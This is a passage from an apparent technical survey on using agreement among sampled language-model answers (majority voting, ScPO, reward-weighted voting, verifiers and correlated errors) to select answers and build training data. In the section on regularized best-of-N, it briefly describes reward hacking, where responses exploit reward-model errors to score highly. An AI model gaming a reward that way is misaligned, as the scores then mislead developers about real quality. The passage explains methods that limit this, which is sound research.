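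Here *y_w* is the chosen response and *y_l* the rejected one. The two losses are the same as in CM-Align, computed for one pair, and α is 1. If the chosen answer has six of the eight votes and the rejected answer has one, the weight is 5/8, or 0.625. If they have four and two votes, the weight is 0.25. A tie has a weight of zero, so it does not affect training.

Compared with giving every pair a weight of 1, using the weights modestly raised accuracy after one round of training, from 58.5% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 15.9% to 17.4% on MATH.

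After the first round, the improved model sampled new responses, and the second round trained on pairs built from them. The first-round model also became the reference model in the DPO loss. To get more training data, Prasad and colleagues had a language model write new problems in the style of the existing ones. These problems came without answers, and the vote threshold removed those on which too few responses agreed.

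Training had made the responses more alike, so Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold for the second round to 70% of the votes on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. They also sampled eight more responses at a temperature of 1.2, because the similarity made rejected responses harder to find. A third round added less than half a point on either test.

### ScPO against ArmoRM

For comparison, Prasad and colleagues built pairs from the responses that ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion weights, scored highest and lowest. They also built pairs from gold labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3 8B with a single, greedily decoded response. The model is the base version for GSM8K and MATH and the instruction-tuned version for ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles.

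| Test | Rounds | Before (%) | ArmoRM pairs (%) | Voted pairs (%) | Gold pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 41.17 | 48.67 | 61.03 | 61.41 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 41.17 | 50.11 | 63.91 | 64.29 |
| MATH | 1 | 14.46 | 18.06 | 17.36 | 18.64 |
| MATH | 2 | 14.46 | 18.08 | 19.72 | 20.32 |
| ZebraLogic | 1 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 17.0 | – |

After two rounds, training on voted pairs gave scores 13.8 points higher than training on ArmoRM pairs on GSM8K and 1.6 points higher on MATH. On both benchmarks, the scores were within a point of those from gold pairs. The total gain from voted pairs on GSM8K was 22.74 points, of which 19.86 came in the first round, although the paper's text attributes the full gain to a single round.

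ArmoRM had an advantage on the two mathematics tests because its developers had trained it on the GSM8K and MATH training problems. It had no such training on ZebraLogic, where training on its pairs made the model slightly worse. The model trained on voted pairs solved 57 more puzzles than the one trained on ArmoRM pairs. Only the test puzzles are public, so both models were trained on the puzzles they were tested on, though without the solutions.

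However, the two methods trained on different data. On MATH, the first round used 6,400 ArmoRM pairs but only about 1,800 voted pairs, two thirds of them from newly written problems. ArmoRM was ahead after that round, and the voted pairs overtook it only after a second round with more new problems. The first round on GSM8K is a fairer test because both methods used about 5,400 existing problems and no new ones. Voted pairs led by 12.4 points in that round, and by 9.9 without the vote-margin weights.

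Much of that lead disappears when the trained models' answers are chosen by a vote among eight responses. First-round GSM8K accuracy was then 70.0% with ArmoRM pairs and 71.5% with voted pairs. Training on voted pairs may therefore have mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise have reached by voting. The gap widened after the second round because accuracy with ArmoRM pairs fell to 61.3%, while accuracy with voted pairs was 71.1%.

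The large lead on GSM8K also shrank with a newer model. When Prasad and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiments with Llama-3.1 8B, training on voted pairs gave 64.2% on GSM8K after two rounds, and training on ArmoRM pairs gave 60.0%. On MATH the scores were 23.2% and 20.7%, though ArmoRM was again ahead after one round.

### Ties, reversed pairs and the vote threshold

Prasad and colleagues used gold labels to check how well agreement and the reward model ArmoRM ordered correct and incorrect responses. On all three datasets, ArmoRM ranked an incorrect response above a correct one more often, while agreement produced more ties. Ties do no harm in ScPO because their weight is zero, but a reversed pair trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. On ZebraLogic, agreement also ordered 12.3% more pairs correctly.

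A developer can use the vote threshold to trade the number of pairs for their quality. Prasad and colleagues varied the threshold on MATH and measured quality as the accuracy of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones.

| Votes required | Accuracy difference (points) | Training pairs | MATH accuracy after one round (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6,700 | 15.44 |
| 30% | 44 | 2,400 | 16.34 |
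| 50% | 57 | 1,800 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 68 | 700 | 14.76 |

Requiring half of the votes worked best. A threshold of 70% gave better pairs but too few of them, and the model barely improved on its original 14.46%. The best threshold depends on the method. Li and colleagues' self-distillation, for example, did better at 30% than at 90%.

Gold labels still help where they exist. Prasad and colleagues reached 66.6% accuracy on GSM8K when they used gold pairs for labeled problems and voted pairs for newly written ones, compared with 64.3% when they used gold pairs alone.

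### Votes, scores and both

More recent comparisons use stronger models, but most of them test selection without training. They show which method finds the better chosen response, though not which one finds the better rejected response. They also include ways of combining votes with scores. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, compared two:

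- **Reward-weighted voting** adds up the reward model's scores for all the responses that give an answer, and selects the answer with the highest total.
- **Pessimistic verification** averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with few votes. The penalty is 0.5 × ln *N* / (*n* + 1), where *N* is the number of responses and *n* the number that give the answer.

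Suppose 30 responses give three different answers, with these scores:

| Answer | Votes | Average score | Highest score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0.22 |
| B | 9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 7.20 | 0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A majority vote selects A, best-of-N selects C, and both combinations select B. Reward-weighted voting can therefore overturn a majority, but it takes more than one high-scoring response to do so.

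Montgomery and colleagues trained a small reward model, with 1.5 billion weights, to score correct solutions to math problems above incorrect ones. They used it to select among 32 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
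| Single response | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Reward-weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-N scored lower than voting on all three mathematics tests and about the same on GPQA. Both combinations scored higher than voting on every test, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. They added little time, since the reward model took 1.7 seconds to score 32 responses that had taken about 24 minutes to generate.

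Best-of-N also stopped improving as the number of responses grew, and eventually got worse. It picks the response with the highest score, so one large error by the reward model can decide the result, and every additional wrong response is another chance for such an error. Suppose the reward model scores one wrong response in 50 above every correct one. With 10 wrong responses, the chance that at least one outscores every correct one is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. Adding or averaging scores over many responses reduces the effect of a single error.

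*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that reward-weighted voting can keep choosing a worse response however many responses the developer samples, even when the reward model is exactly right. For example, suppose a mediocre answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up 60% of responses, while the best answer has a reward of 1 and makes up 5%. The mediocre answer's total reward will be about six times the best answer's. With an exact reward model, best-of-N would pick the best answer if it appeared even once.

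Better scores can still improve a weighted vote. *Compare to Correct* (2026) adjusts the votes by comparing pairs of responses. It reports average gains of about one point over voting weighted by a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution.

### Reward models that beat the vote

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested four larger reward models, all specialized in mathematics, on 12 responses per question from Qwen3-235B. The last row of the table shows the share of questions with at least one correct response, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

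| Method | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 26.8 |
| Best possible | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

On AIME 2024, AceMath-72B-RM selected a correct answer for all 17 of the 30 problems that had a correct response among the samples, while the vote was right on 11. On GPQA, whose science questions lie outside the reward models' specialty, all four did worse than the vote. Like ArmoRM's failure on ZebraLogic, this suggests that reward models choose poorly on unfamiliar material. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four also did worse than the vote on MATH-500.

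Liu also had four models from different developers answer each question once and took a vote among them. The vote scored at least as well as every reward model on all four tests. It is a form of agreement too, but it uses information from other models, which repeated samples from one model cannot provide.

A reward model's advantage should appear mainly where correct responses are in the minority. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on 141 such GSM8K questions, a trained verifier (a model that scores solutions for correctness) selected a right answer 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the vote. On the 331 questions where most responses were correct, the verifier was right 92.7% of the time and the vote 99.7%. The verifier gained about 27 questions in the first group and lost about 23 in the second, for about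 four more right answers overall.

The same verifier did much better on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When only a minority of the sampled responses were correct, it was right on 93% of the puzzles, compared with 39% for the vote. On the other puzzles, it did no worse than the vote. This is probably because Countdown solutions are easy to check by doing the arithmetic.

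### How strong must the evidence be?

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, give a rule for when a checker should overrule a vote. The rule uses odds, meaning the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Let ρ(*v*) be the odds for an answer with *v* votes. The strength of the checker's approval is its likelihood ratio:

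$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{approval}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A checker that approves 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a likelihood ratio of 8. Its approval justifies choosing an answer with *v_c* votes over the leading answer, with *v_m* votes, only if

$$\Lambda>\frac{\rho(v_m)}{\rho(v_c)}$$

Agrawal and colleagues sampled four responses per question from small models. On a development set from GSM8K, answers with three votes were right 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5), and answers with one vote were right 9.7% of the time (odds of 0.11). To overturn a 3–1 vote, evidence from a reward model must therefore favor the one-vote answer by a likelihood ratio of about 32. The ratio needed to select a one-vote answer falls to about 10 when the votes split 2–1–1, and any ratio above 1 is enough to break a 2–2 tie.

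These figures also help explain why training on voted pairs can work well. An answer with one vote out of four was wrong about 90% of the time, so voting is a reliable way to find a response to reject, even when it's unclear whether the leading answer is correct.

The checker was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model much larger than the models that produced the responses. When it labeled each solution as sound or flawed, its likelihood ratio was 47.5 on GSM8K, 11.8 on MATH-500 and 48.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance examination. When the small models checked their own solutions, the ratio was 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500, too low to justify overturning a vote that wasn't tied. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points when they overturned such votes anyway. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) similarly finds that models choosing their own best response score 2 to 14 points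 below a vote that uses the same compute.

The large checker did best when it could reason freely and pick the best solution. It received the different answers without their vote counts, and only when the four responses disagreed.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | JEEBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Selection by gpt-oss-120b | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Best possible | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

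It corrected 264 of the vote's errors across the three tests and introduced only six new ones. Half of the questions were altered versions of existing problems, and gpt-oss-120b had helped approve them by solving them correctly, which could have inflated the results. On the unaltered questions, it still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points.

Agrawal and colleagues did not test how well gpt-oss-120b would answer the questions itself. Ma and Zhang made this kind of comparison with other models. They replaced an 8-billion-weight model's voted answer with a stronger model's answer when at least five of the stronger model's eight responses agreed on a different one. This raised the smaller model's accuracy by 7 to 14 points, but a plain vote among the stronger model's eight responses scored slightly higher. A developer who can run a much stronger model may therefore do better to take reference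 answers directly from it.

Running programs is another source of outside evidence. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs per question. When at least six programs returned the same answer and it differed from the vote, they used the programs' answer instead. This corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none, although the programs came from the same model as the original responses.

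Better selection doesn't always improve training to the same degree. For instance, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning on majority votes can give results close to those from verified rewards.

### Regularized best-of-N

Reward-weighted voting doesn't apply directly to free text, which has no final answers to count. Jinnai and colleagues instead add the agreement score to the reward:

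$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_i}\;\big[R(x,y_i)+\beta\,a_i\big]$$

*R*(*x*, *y_i*) is the reward model's score for response *y_i* to prompt *x*, and *a_i* is that response's agreement score. The weight β, which is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss, sets how much agreement counts. At β = 0 the method is ordinary best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches selection by agreement alone. Suppose one response has a reward of 3.0 and an agreement score of 0.60, and another has 2.9 and 0.85. With β at 0.5, the totals are 3.30 and 3.325, so the method selects the second, more typical response despite its lower reward.

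The added term is meant to limit reward hacking, in which responses get high scores that don't reflect their quality. A response with an unusually high reward may be excellent, or it may exploit an error in the reward model. The term therefore requires a larger reward advantage when a response is unlike the others.

Jinnai and colleagues tested the combined method with three weak reward models on requests for help and on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. They judged the results with Eurus, a more accurate reward model whose rankings correlated with those of the weak models at only 0.32 to 0.40. With up to 128 responses per prompt, the combined method beat both best-of-N and agreement alone in most settings. Its responses scored lower than best-of-N's on the weak reward models but higher on Eurus, as one would expect if it reduced reward hacking.

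The best β varied from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the dataset, so a developer has to tune it. Ten example prompts were enough to find a good value, but tuning still requires a trusted judge for those examples.

The method also produced better training data. Jinnai and colleagues used the response it selected as the chosen one and the response with the lowest reward as the rejected one. Models trained on these pairs with DPO scored higher on Eurus than models trained on ordinary best-of-N pairs. The researchers also used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the models, but collected no human ratings. Agreement affected only the chosen response in each pair, so the experiment doesn't test whether using agreement to pick the rejected response would help.

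*RoBoN* (2025) uses a similar mixture of reward and agreement to select among responses from several models and also reports that agreement can reduce reward hacking.

### Agreement as a tie-breaker

When a direct measure of quality is available, agreement can have a smaller role. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model to write workflows, which are plans that divide a task into steps for other language models to carry out. Existing systems often produce a different workflow when a user rewords a request. RobustFlow is meant to make the workflows consistent without making them much less effective.

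The training data groups each request with five rewordings. The model writes several workflows for every version, and software merges those with the same structure while keeping a count of how often each occurs. It then selects the workflow with the highest value of

$$s(w)+\lambda\,\frac{v(w)}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here *s*(*w*) is the workflow's measured quality from 0 to 1, *v*(*w*) is the number of times it occurs, and |𝒴| is the total number of workflows in the group. Quality is the share of correct answers for mathematics, the share of tests passed for code, and word overlap with the correct answer for other questions. The method therefore needs known correct answers or tests.

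Xu and colleagues intend frequency only to break ties, but it can override a difference in quality if λ is large enough. Suppose one workflow has a quality of 0.90 and makes up 10% of the group, while another has a quality of 0.88 and makes up 60%. The better workflow scores higher when λ is 0.01 (0.901 to 0.886), but the more common one scores higher when λ is 0.1 (0.94 to 0.91).

The selected workflow becomes the chosen response for all six versions of the request, and lower-ranked workflows become the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues compared this method with DPO on pairs ranked by quality alone, starting both from the same fine-tuned model and using MBPP, a set of programming problems. Consistency is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the workflow's steps stay the same when the request changes.

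| Training | Consistency of steps | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.66 | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs ranked by quality | 0.49 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then RobustFlow pairs | 0.88 | 81.9 |

RobustFlow made the workflows much more consistent, but its solve rate was 4.9 points lower than with ranking by quality alone. If frequency only broke ties, the chosen workflows would be just as good under both rankings, so tie-breaking alone is unlikely to explain the loss. Training on one workflow for all six versions of a request is a more likely cause of both changes.

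## When does agreement mean that an answer is correct?

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first question, it gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On the second, it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time. A majority vote among 100 responses will be right about 99% of the time on the first question and wrong about 98% of the time on the second.

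The wrong answer also looks more reliable. Vote share, the fraction of responses that give the most frequent answer, will be about 40% for the correct answer to the first question and 60% for the wrong answer to the second. ScPO's first round on mathematics kept only answers with at least half of the votes. With 100 responses per question, that rule would usually drop the correct answer and keep the wrong one.

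In a large enough sample, the winner of the vote is the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to produce. The correct answer leads the most common wrong one by 20 points on the first question and trails it by 20 on the second.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of responses a vote needs grows with one over the square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable answers. If the leading wrong answer on the first question had a probability of 30% instead of 20%, the gap would halve and the vote would need about four times as many responses.

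### How often the modal answer is wrong

Wrong answers win votes fairly often. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports the results of voting among nine responses per problem. A wrong answer won on 28.4% of the problems with GPT-4.1 mini and on 27.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, these totals include the 6.6% of problems where the correct answer appeared but lost the vote, and the 21% to 22% where none of the nine responses was correct.

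Vote share still gives some indication of whether the majority answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between the two in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested, but never above 0.6. The correlation between vote share and accuracy in the ScPO experiments was higher, at about 0.8.

High agreement can also be misleading on hard questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a finding from the same study that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's responses to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is approximate because students on a graduate course ran the tests and did not record which version of the model they used.

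### Modal error and sampling variation

A vote can go wrong in two ways. The modal answer may itself be wrong, or the modal answer may be right but lose in a particular sample by chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two mathematically. (This is a different group from the one that introduced self-consistency.)

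Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers and an odd number of responses, *m*. Let *p* be the probability that a single response is correct. *B* is 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. *V* is the probability that the winner of the vote differs from the modal answer. The probability *U* that the vote gives a wrong answer is then

$$U=B+(1-2B)V$$

If the modal answer is right, *U* equals *V*, and the vote fails only through bad luck. If the modal answer is wrong, *U* equals 1 − *V*, and the vote succeeds only through good luck. The role of luck shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows:

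$$V\le\exp\!\big(-2m(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$$

With 31 responses, the vote is wrong at most about 8% of the time if *p* is 0.7, and at least about 92% of the time if *p* is 0.3. These limits are loose, and the exact figures are about 1% and 99%. With 63 responses, the limits become 0.6% and 99.4%. Adding responses therefore makes the vote more accurate when *p* is 0.7 and less accurate when *p* is 0.3.

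As the number of responses per question grows, the vote's error rate across a set of questions approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of a model trained on voted preference pairs, and this bound includes the same share. Neither more responses per question nor more training pairs will reduce that share.

A developer without gold labels generally can't tell which questions are affected, because a wrong answer with 70% of the probability produces the same pattern of votes as a right answer with 70%. Statistical tests for when to stop sampling have the same limitation. The method in *CITE* (2026), for instance, can establish with a chosen error rate that an answer is the most probable one, but not that it is correct.

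### Smaller updates when the vote is close

Wang and colleagues designed a training method, PC-Dr.DPO, to limit the damage from sampling variation. (The name stands for Prompt-Conditional Distributionally Robust DPO.) The model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers, in repeated rounds:

1. The model samples 32 responses to a question, and software selects one final answer as the pseudo-label. In the first round it uses a majority vote. In later rounds it adds up how much the latest training made the responses behind each answer more likely, and selects the answer with the highest total.
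2. Software builds eight preference pairs. The chosen response in each gives the selected answer, and the rejected one gives a different answer.
3. Software calculates the vote share and multiplies it by 2 to get a number *b*.
4. The eight pairs receive weights that depend on *b*, and the model trains on them with a modified DPO loss.

The weight of pair *i* is

$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/b}}{\sum_k\nu_k^{1/b}}$$

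Here *ν_i* is the number inside the logarithm of the DPO loss. It is close to 1 if the model has moved towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and close to 0 if it has moved the other way. In ordinary DPO, the model learns most from pairs with a low *ν*. A small *b* shifts weight away from those pairs, which makes the update smaller.

For example, take two pairs with *ν* at 0.8 and 0.4. If nearly all responses give the same answer, *b* is close to 2 and the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41. If the vote share is only 25%, *b* is 0.5 and the weights are 0.80 and 0.20. The upper limit on the update's size is proportional to the weighted average of 1 − *ν*, which falls from about 0.37 in the first case to 0.28 in the second.

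The effect is probably small in practice. At the start of each round, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so *ν* is 0.5 for every pair and the weights are equal whatever the vote share. The weighting can only make a difference in later updates in that round.

A second safeguard covers questions on which all 32 responses agree. These questions provide no preference pairs, but the software stores their responses. If the selected answer later changes, the model trains on the stored responses instead of the new pairs. Removing this safeguard lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. The safeguard would also preserve a wrong answer if all 32 responses had once agreed on it.

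Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and compared PC-Dr.DPO with three other label-free methods, including TTRL. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of them in 24 of 30 settings. Those 24 include 18 wins, four ties, and two settings in which all four methods collapsed. On MATH-500, PC-Dr.DPO led TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

In a separate test with Qwen2.5-3B, keeping *b* constant instead of tying it to the vote share lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. AMC has only 83 problems, so the MATH-500 result is the more reliable estimate of the benefit.

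PC-Dr.DPO does not protect against errors when the most common answer is wrong. In the opening examples, it would be more cautious about the correct answer, which has 40% of the votes, than about the wrong one, which has 60%. This caution has a drawback, because CANON gained most from questions whose most common answer was right but had less than half of the votes.

The weakness appeared when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Before training, 0.8% of its responses were correct, so almost every pseudo-label was wrong. During training, the average vote share rose to nearly 1, while accuracy fell to zero. Because *b* rises with the vote share, the method became less conservative as the model's responses converged on wrong answers.

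### How widely the errors are spread

A wrong answer can win a large vote share only if many errors coincide. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this observation into a rule. Let *p* be the probability of the correct answer and *q* the probability of the most common wrong answer. The errors have a spread of at least *L* if

$$q\le\frac{1-p}{L}$$

If the errors divide evenly among three wrong answers, *L* is 3. If they are all the same, *L* is 1. If the modal answer is wrong, its probability is *q*, which is at most (1 − *p*)/*L* and therefore at most 1/*L*. A modal answer with a probability above 1/*L* must therefore be correct.

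In the first opening example, *L* is 3 and the threshold is 33%, so the answer with 40% passes. In the second, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 100%, so no vote share can prove that an answer is correct. *L* can't exceed the number of possible wrong answers, so it is at most 3 on a multiple-choice question with four options and always 1 on a yes-or-no question.

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *L*, and estimating *L* requires gold labels. Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring *L* on questions with known answers, then using the resulting threshold on similar questions without known answers. They measured it on questions about charts. A program draws each chart from a table of data, so the correct answer to a question such as which bar is tallest follows exactly from the table. The program can also redraw the chart with different colors, fonts, gridlines or plotting software without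 changing the answer.

They generated 1,050 questions about seven types of chart and drew each chart in eight styles. Three models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, answered each question once per drawing. The models used greedy decoding, so any disagreement among a model's eight answers to a question came from the drawing styles rather than random sampling.

### Why vote share is too high

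The rule concerns the modal answer's true probability, but a developer sees only its vote share in a sample. On average, the vote share is higher than the true probability, because the winning answer often wins partly by luck.

Khanbayov and Kurban give the example of four answers with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. With two responses, the leading answer's vote share is 100% if they agree, which happens 34% of the time, and 50% if they don't. The average is 67%, which is 17 points higher than the most likely answer's true probability. With eight responses, the average is still about 4 points too high.

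This bias weakens any filter based on vote share. In the first opening example, no answer has a probability above 40%, yet some answer receives at least half of the votes in about 57% of eight-response samples.

An unbiased alternative is the fraction of all pairs of responses that agree, which is the average agreement score under exact matching. It estimates a slightly different quantity, the probability that two responses agree. If the most likely answer has probability p, the probability of agreement lies between p² and p (here it is 34%, between 25% and 50%). On the charts, pairwise agreement averaged 9 to 11 points below vote share.

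### The measured spread

Khanbayov and Kurban estimated *L* for every question that had a non-numerical answer and on which the most common answer was wrong. The median was 1.33 for the two Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 67%.

A vote share above such a threshold is evidence that the answer is correct, but not proof. Half of the wrong majorities had an *L* at or below the median, and in 27% to 31% of them *L* was exactly 1, meaning every error was the same. A threshold that guaranteed correctness for every question would have to be based on the smallest *L*, which is 1, and no answer would pass it. Even when all eight answers agreed, they were right only 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the model.

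Althoubi measured the spread of errors in text-only models and found that step-by-step reasoning reduces it. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a "thinking" stage using the same weights, so any difference between the two modes must come from the thinking. Althoubi sampled eight responses to each of 1,171 questions in both modes. The table shows the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match.

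| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off (%) | 8B, thinking on (%) | 32B, thinking off (%) | 32B, thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38 | 51 | 30 | 49 |
| AIME | 14 | 26 | 10 | 19 |
| AMC | 22 | 25 | 16 | 59 |
| GPQA | 65 | 77 | 61 | 74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60 | 75 | 59 | 77 |

Thinking raised the probability in all ten comparisons. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, but an increase in all ten is unlikely to be. The models also made fewer errors with thinking on, so the probability could have risen because the questions they still got wrong were ones with a single tempting mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The probability was still higher with thinking in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

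Errors coincided much more often on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, than on AIME, where an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The probability that two errors coincide can't exceed the most common wrong answer's share of the errors. On GPQA with thinking, that share therefore averaged at least 74% to 77%, which corresponds to an *L* of about 1.3 or less. This is close to the figures for charts.

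Thinking also made errors rarer, so voting was no less useful overall. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the responses were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the ten comparisons. A reasoning model's voted answer is therefore more likely to be right, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to have broad support among the responses.

Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of the model's confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

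### Correlated errors

The model samples each response independently, but all the responses come from the same weights and prompt, so their errors can be correlated. Different models can also share errors.

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu study debate, in which models read one another's answers and then revise their own. Their theory predicts that the final answers become less accurate as more of the models hold the same wrong belief, which they call a shared misconception. They argue that adding models is unlikely to help because different developers train on much of the same text, so a misconception that one model learned from its training data will probably appear in others.

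Statisticians express the cost of correlated errors as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of voters and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. The *n* voters count as *n* independent voters if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if they always make the same errors. The effective number of voters can't exceed 1/ρ̄, however many voters there are.

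Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

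When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The vote scored 72.0% on this dataset, against 71.8% for the best single model, and scored lower than the best single model on two other datasets. These tasks have only two or three possible answers, so wrong answers can easily match.

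Using different models seems to make judges more independent than using different prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges made by combining several models and prompts. The correlation between errors averaged 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. At those correlations, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent votes within one family and 2.9 across families.

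Adding a second model helps only if that model is good enough. Estornell and Liu compared ordinary debates among six copies of one model with debates among mixed groups, made up of three copies each of two models. On four benchmarks, all 12 mixed groups scored lower than six copies of the better model in the pair, though some differences were small. Liu's vote among four different models was more successful, but those models were newer and did not read one another's answers.

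### Changing the input instead of resampling

If a wrong answer depends on some accidental feature of the input, changing that feature could break up the false majority. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by comparing two votes, each among eight answers. The first vote sampled eight responses to a single drawing of the chart at a temperature of 0.7. The second took one greedy response to each of eight drawings of the chart.

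| Model | Single answer (%) | Vote, same drawing (%) | Vote, eight drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.1 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 56.3 | 57.6 | 62.4 |

Resampling barely changed accuracy, while redrawing raised it by 5.5 to 6.1 points over a single answer. The two votes also used different temperatures, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the greedy single answers show that temperature alone can't explain the improvement.

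The choice of plotting library had the largest effect on how often answers disagreed. Two answers disagreed 45.7% of the time when the drawings came from different libraries and 35.5% of the time when they came from the same one. Labels on the bars had a smaller effect (42.6% against 38.3%), and most of the other style changes had no detectable effect. A developer who wants varied input therefore has to find out which changes affect the answers.

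Khanbayov and Kurban also report that vote share predicts correctness better when the votes come from different drawings, but their test favors that result. It counts a question as correct only if more than half of the answers to the eight drawings are right, so a question with a vote share of half or less counts as wrong almost by definition. The accuracy figures in the table do not have this problem.

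Varying the prompt was less successful in mathematics. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) had gpt-oss-120b attempt 50 olympiad-level problems and took a vote among eight responses to each. With the same prompt every time, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs.

Nitarach then divided the eight responses among four prompts. One was the original, and the others told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to identify the type of problem before solving it. Three mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. Nitarach concludes that more variety worsens performance, but scores from the single prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 across runs, so these results show no clear effect.

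There are probably two reasons why redrawing helped and new prompts did not. First, resampling does not remove some sources of error. The image models misread at least one value in about 80% of the chart questions, and all eight responses to a drawing depend on the same image. In mathematics, by contrast, the model already tries different approaches when it samples at a temperature of 1. Second, the redrawn charts contained the same information as the originals, whereas the alternative prompts were somewhat weaker than the original, solving 36 to 39 problems when used alone.

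Althoubi cites a test on multiple-choice questions in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, which suggests that part of the agreement had come from an option's position rather than its content. A developer could shuffle the options separately for each response and count votes by content, so that a preference for the first option would no longer favor a particular answer.

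### Training on the chart consensus

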